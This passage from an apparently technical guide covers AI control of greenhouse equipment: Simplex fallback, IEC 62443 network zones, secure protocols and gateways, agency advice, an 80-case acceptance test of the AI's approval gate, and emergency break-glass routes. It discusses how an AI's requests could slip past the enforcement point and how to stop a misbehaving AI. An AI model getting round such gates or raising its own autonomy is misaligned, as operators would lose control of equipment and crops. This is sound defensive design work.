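With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the robot never used the last 32 centimetres of its permitted range because it switched early. A greenhouse owner should likewise set the look-ahead from tests in the real building, such as how fast a room warms when the cooling stops, because a short look-ahead may seem safe in a digital twin.

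*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related arrangement in two commercial buildings, where an AI called BCOOLER chose setpoints for the cooling systems. It returned control to the existing rules when it had no safe action available. The researchers alternated daily between the AI and the existing rules and discarded the first two hours of data after each handover, presumably because the previous controller's effects lingered. A greenhouse may also take hours to settle after a takeover, which is another reason to avoid unnecessary ones.

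Simplex has two important gaps. The monitor depends on sensors, so a false reading can trigger the wrong response. It also enforces only the limits that someone has defined. For example, a ruinous light schedule wouldn't violate a temperature limit, so the authority envelope has to prevent it.

### Network zones and security levels

The enforcement point is useful only if other devices can't go around it. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a network into zones of devices with similar security needs. Traffic between zones passes through controlled connections called conduits, such as firewalls. In a greenhouse, the AI could be in one zone and the equipment in another, with the enforcement point on the only conduit between them.

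The standards define four security levels by the kind of attacker a zone should resist. SL 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and SL 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills. SL 3 covers sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and SL 4 covers those who also have extensive resources. Security levels are separate from autonomy levels, so a system at L2 doesn't necessarily meet SL 2.

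Vakhnovskyi recommends security level (SL) 2 as the minimum for commercial greenhouses, with targets of SL 1–2 for sensors and actuators, SL 2–3 for edge controllers, and SL 3–4 for the cloud. Sensors and actuators get the lowest target even though a command to one of them can kill a crop. Many old devices can't meet a higher level on their own, so the zone boundary has to protect them.

Basic network separation is cheap. For small farms, Vakhnovskyi prices a firewall at $300–500 and a managed switch at $200–600, before labour. He reports that none of the ten suppliers he surveyed holds an IEC 62443 certification. Water utilities have security gaps too. By October 2026, attacks had reached hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states, according to an industry coalition that wants mandatory rules. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports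 that many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network.

### Secure protocols and gateways for old devices

BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC) gives each device a certificate and encrypts its messages, so an air-conditioning unit can reject a setpoint from an unknown laptop. Modbus/TCP Security adds similar protection to Modbus. The enforcement point still has to check what each sender is allowed to do.

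Vakhnovskyi describes adoption of BACnet/SC in greenhouse controllers as minimal, and Modbus/TCP Security as "effectively unadopted". CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, notes that even when equipment supports secure protocols, they are often turned off to simplify integration or keep older equipment working. An owner should therefore check that the secure protocol is turned on, as well as listed in the product's data sheet.

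Certificates also expire. If a boiler's certificate expires on a January night, its encrypted connection to the controller may fail. CISA considers digital signatures generally safer than full encryption for OT, because equipment can keep working with an expired certificate if its messages remain readable. But equipment that accepts an expired signature loses some protection. The owner should set an alarm for certificates about to expire, and the boiler should keep a safe setpoint of its own.

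For devices that can't use a secure protocol, CISA recommends a gateway. It accepts authenticated, encrypted messages on one side and passes ordinary Modbus to the old device on the other. Sain and colleagues built a prototype that makes old devices available through the more secure OPC UA. It added little delay or computing load:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Total delay | Under 2.6 milliseconds |
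| Memory | 6–19 MiB |
| Processor use | 0.75–3.16% |

That delay is negligible for a room that takes minutes to warm. The tests used a laboratory network in which a small computer imitated an insecure temperature controller, so they don't show how well the gateway would work with a 15-year-old chiller. The cable between the gateway and the old device also remains unprotected, so both should be in the same locked cabinet. The gateway should accept commands only from the enforcement point.

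### What government agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025) announced guidance on AI in operational technology from US and Australian agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. CISA and ASD's ACSC, its lead authors, advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop because of safety concerns and delays. They also advise setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control and keeping language models out of safety decisions.

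The guidance doesn't forbid L3, but the owner must justify using it. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds for returning to conventional control. For a greenhouse, the threshold might be an hour a day with the vapour pressure deficit out of range, or two fallback takeovers in a week.

The agencies also prefer systems that push data out of the OT network over ones that give an AI standing access into it. This suits L1 and L2, where the AI only needs readings and a person can enter the changes. At L3 the AI's requests have to enter the network. The enforcement point could collect them every minute from a mailbox outside the OT network, so that nothing outside opens a connection inwards. The requests could still be harmful, but an intruder who took over a cloud-based AI could reach the OT network only by leaving requests in the mailbox.

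CISA's zero trust guide, published on 29 April 2026, says that applying office-style zero trust across OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible", because old devices may not support it and interruptions have physical consequences. It recommends protecting weak devices with controls placed outside them, keeping safety systems separate from control systems, and designing each zone to keep running without the others, and it calls emergency access "non-negotiable".

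Both documents are advisory and are most useful as a list of questions for suppliers, such as whether the product works without the supplier's cloud and whether the owner can turn off its AI.

### An acceptance test with 80 cases

Before putting an AI in control, the owner should test whether the finished system refuses the requests it should. Four autonomy levels, five interfaces and four roles give 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations. In this example, every test sends the same request to raise the zone 3 temperature setpoint from 24 to 24.5 °C, with no approval attached. Each table cell covers all four levels.

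| Interface | AI | Operator | Supplier's technician | Unidentified caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI request channel | Refuse at L1 and L2, allow at L3 and L4 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Operator screen | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Remote dashboard | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maintenance connection | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Field network | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

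The expected results are 10 allowed requests and 70 refusals. At L2, the refused request becomes a proposal for the operator. The allowed requests matter too, because a switched-off system would pass all 70 refusal tests.

Testers should confirm the setpoint on the equipment after every attempt, because the air-conditioning unit's setpoint could change even when the system returns an "access denied" message. They should also run all 80 tests. If only one result is wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss it three times out of four.

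Testing one request isn't enough, because the software may protect temperature but not lighting. Repeating the test for the six settings in the L3 table gives 480 cases, or 80 minutes at ten seconds each. Changes to the autonomy level and the gains need their own tests. The tests should run in an empty zone and be repeated after every software update. CISA warns that ordinary network scans can knock old devices offline, so a technician should know how to restart each device before testing the field network.

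The 80 cases don't cover timing or failures, which need separate tests:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send an approved command after the approval has expired | Refuse, and keep the present setpoint |
| Send the same approved command twice | Carry out the first and refuse the second |
| Lower the level while a command waits in the queue | Refuse the waiting command |
| Disconnect the operator's screen while a proposal waits | Let the proposal lapse |
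| Disconnect the AI for 15 minutes, then reconnect it | Run the fallback, and carry out no old requests |
| Disconnect the equipment before it confirms a write | Read the setpoint before trying again |
| Switch off the enforcement point | Keep the equipment on safe local settings, with the interlocks working |

For the last test, a technician could apply test gas to the carbon dioxide sensor and check that the valve closes and the fan starts.

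### When security checks delay urgent action

Operators may reasonably object to checks that slow them down in an emergency. Most of the delay comes from steps that involve people, such as finding a password, waiting for a login code on a phone with no signal, or getting a second person's approval. Such delays are too long for an aeroponic crop without irrigation. The automatic checks are rarely the problem. Sain and colleagues' gateway took less than 3 milliseconds, and Jäger and colleagues' switching decision took at most about 4 milliseconds.

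Stopping a dangerous machine should require no login. A button wired directly to a pump's power supply works even if the edge controller has crashed or an intruder controls it. Hand valves and local switches also need to work without the controller, because someone may have to start the irrigation as well as stop it.

In some emergencies, an operator needs software access, for example to open 200 vents when the normal login system is down. CISA suggests break-glass accounts, which are short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts. The password could be kept in a sealed envelope in the control room, and using it should alert the owner immediately. The account should let a person operate the equipment but not raise the AI's autonomy level.

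Every emergency route bypasses the approval gate, so an intruder could exploit it. Physical controls limit this risk because a remote intruder can't turn a hand valve. The break-glass account is more exposed, so it should work only from a screen on the site.

A greenhouse also needs separate controls for stopping the AI and stopping a machine. The first hands control to the fallback, so the heating keeps running. The second cuts power to one pump or fan. If the only option is a main switch, an operator who uses it to stop a misbehaving AI also turns off the cooling, and in summer the crop may not survive.

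The same problem arises during a cyberattack. CISA warns that isolating operational technology too aggressively can disrupt critical processes. Shutting down may be right if attackers reach the safety network, but it may not be justified for an infected engineering computer that is already disconnected. If an intruder could disable a greenhouse's carbon dioxide alarm, staff should leave the room and shut off the gas from outside, but keep the ventilation running.

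In July 2026, CISA and allied agencies published a guide to building isolation points into OT in advance, so that essential services can continue during an attack (reported in Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*). A greenhouse's isolation point could be one labelled switch that cuts every outside connection and leaves the local control loops running. Staff should test the switch on a mild day, with a technician at the hand valves, and time how long the site can run isolated.
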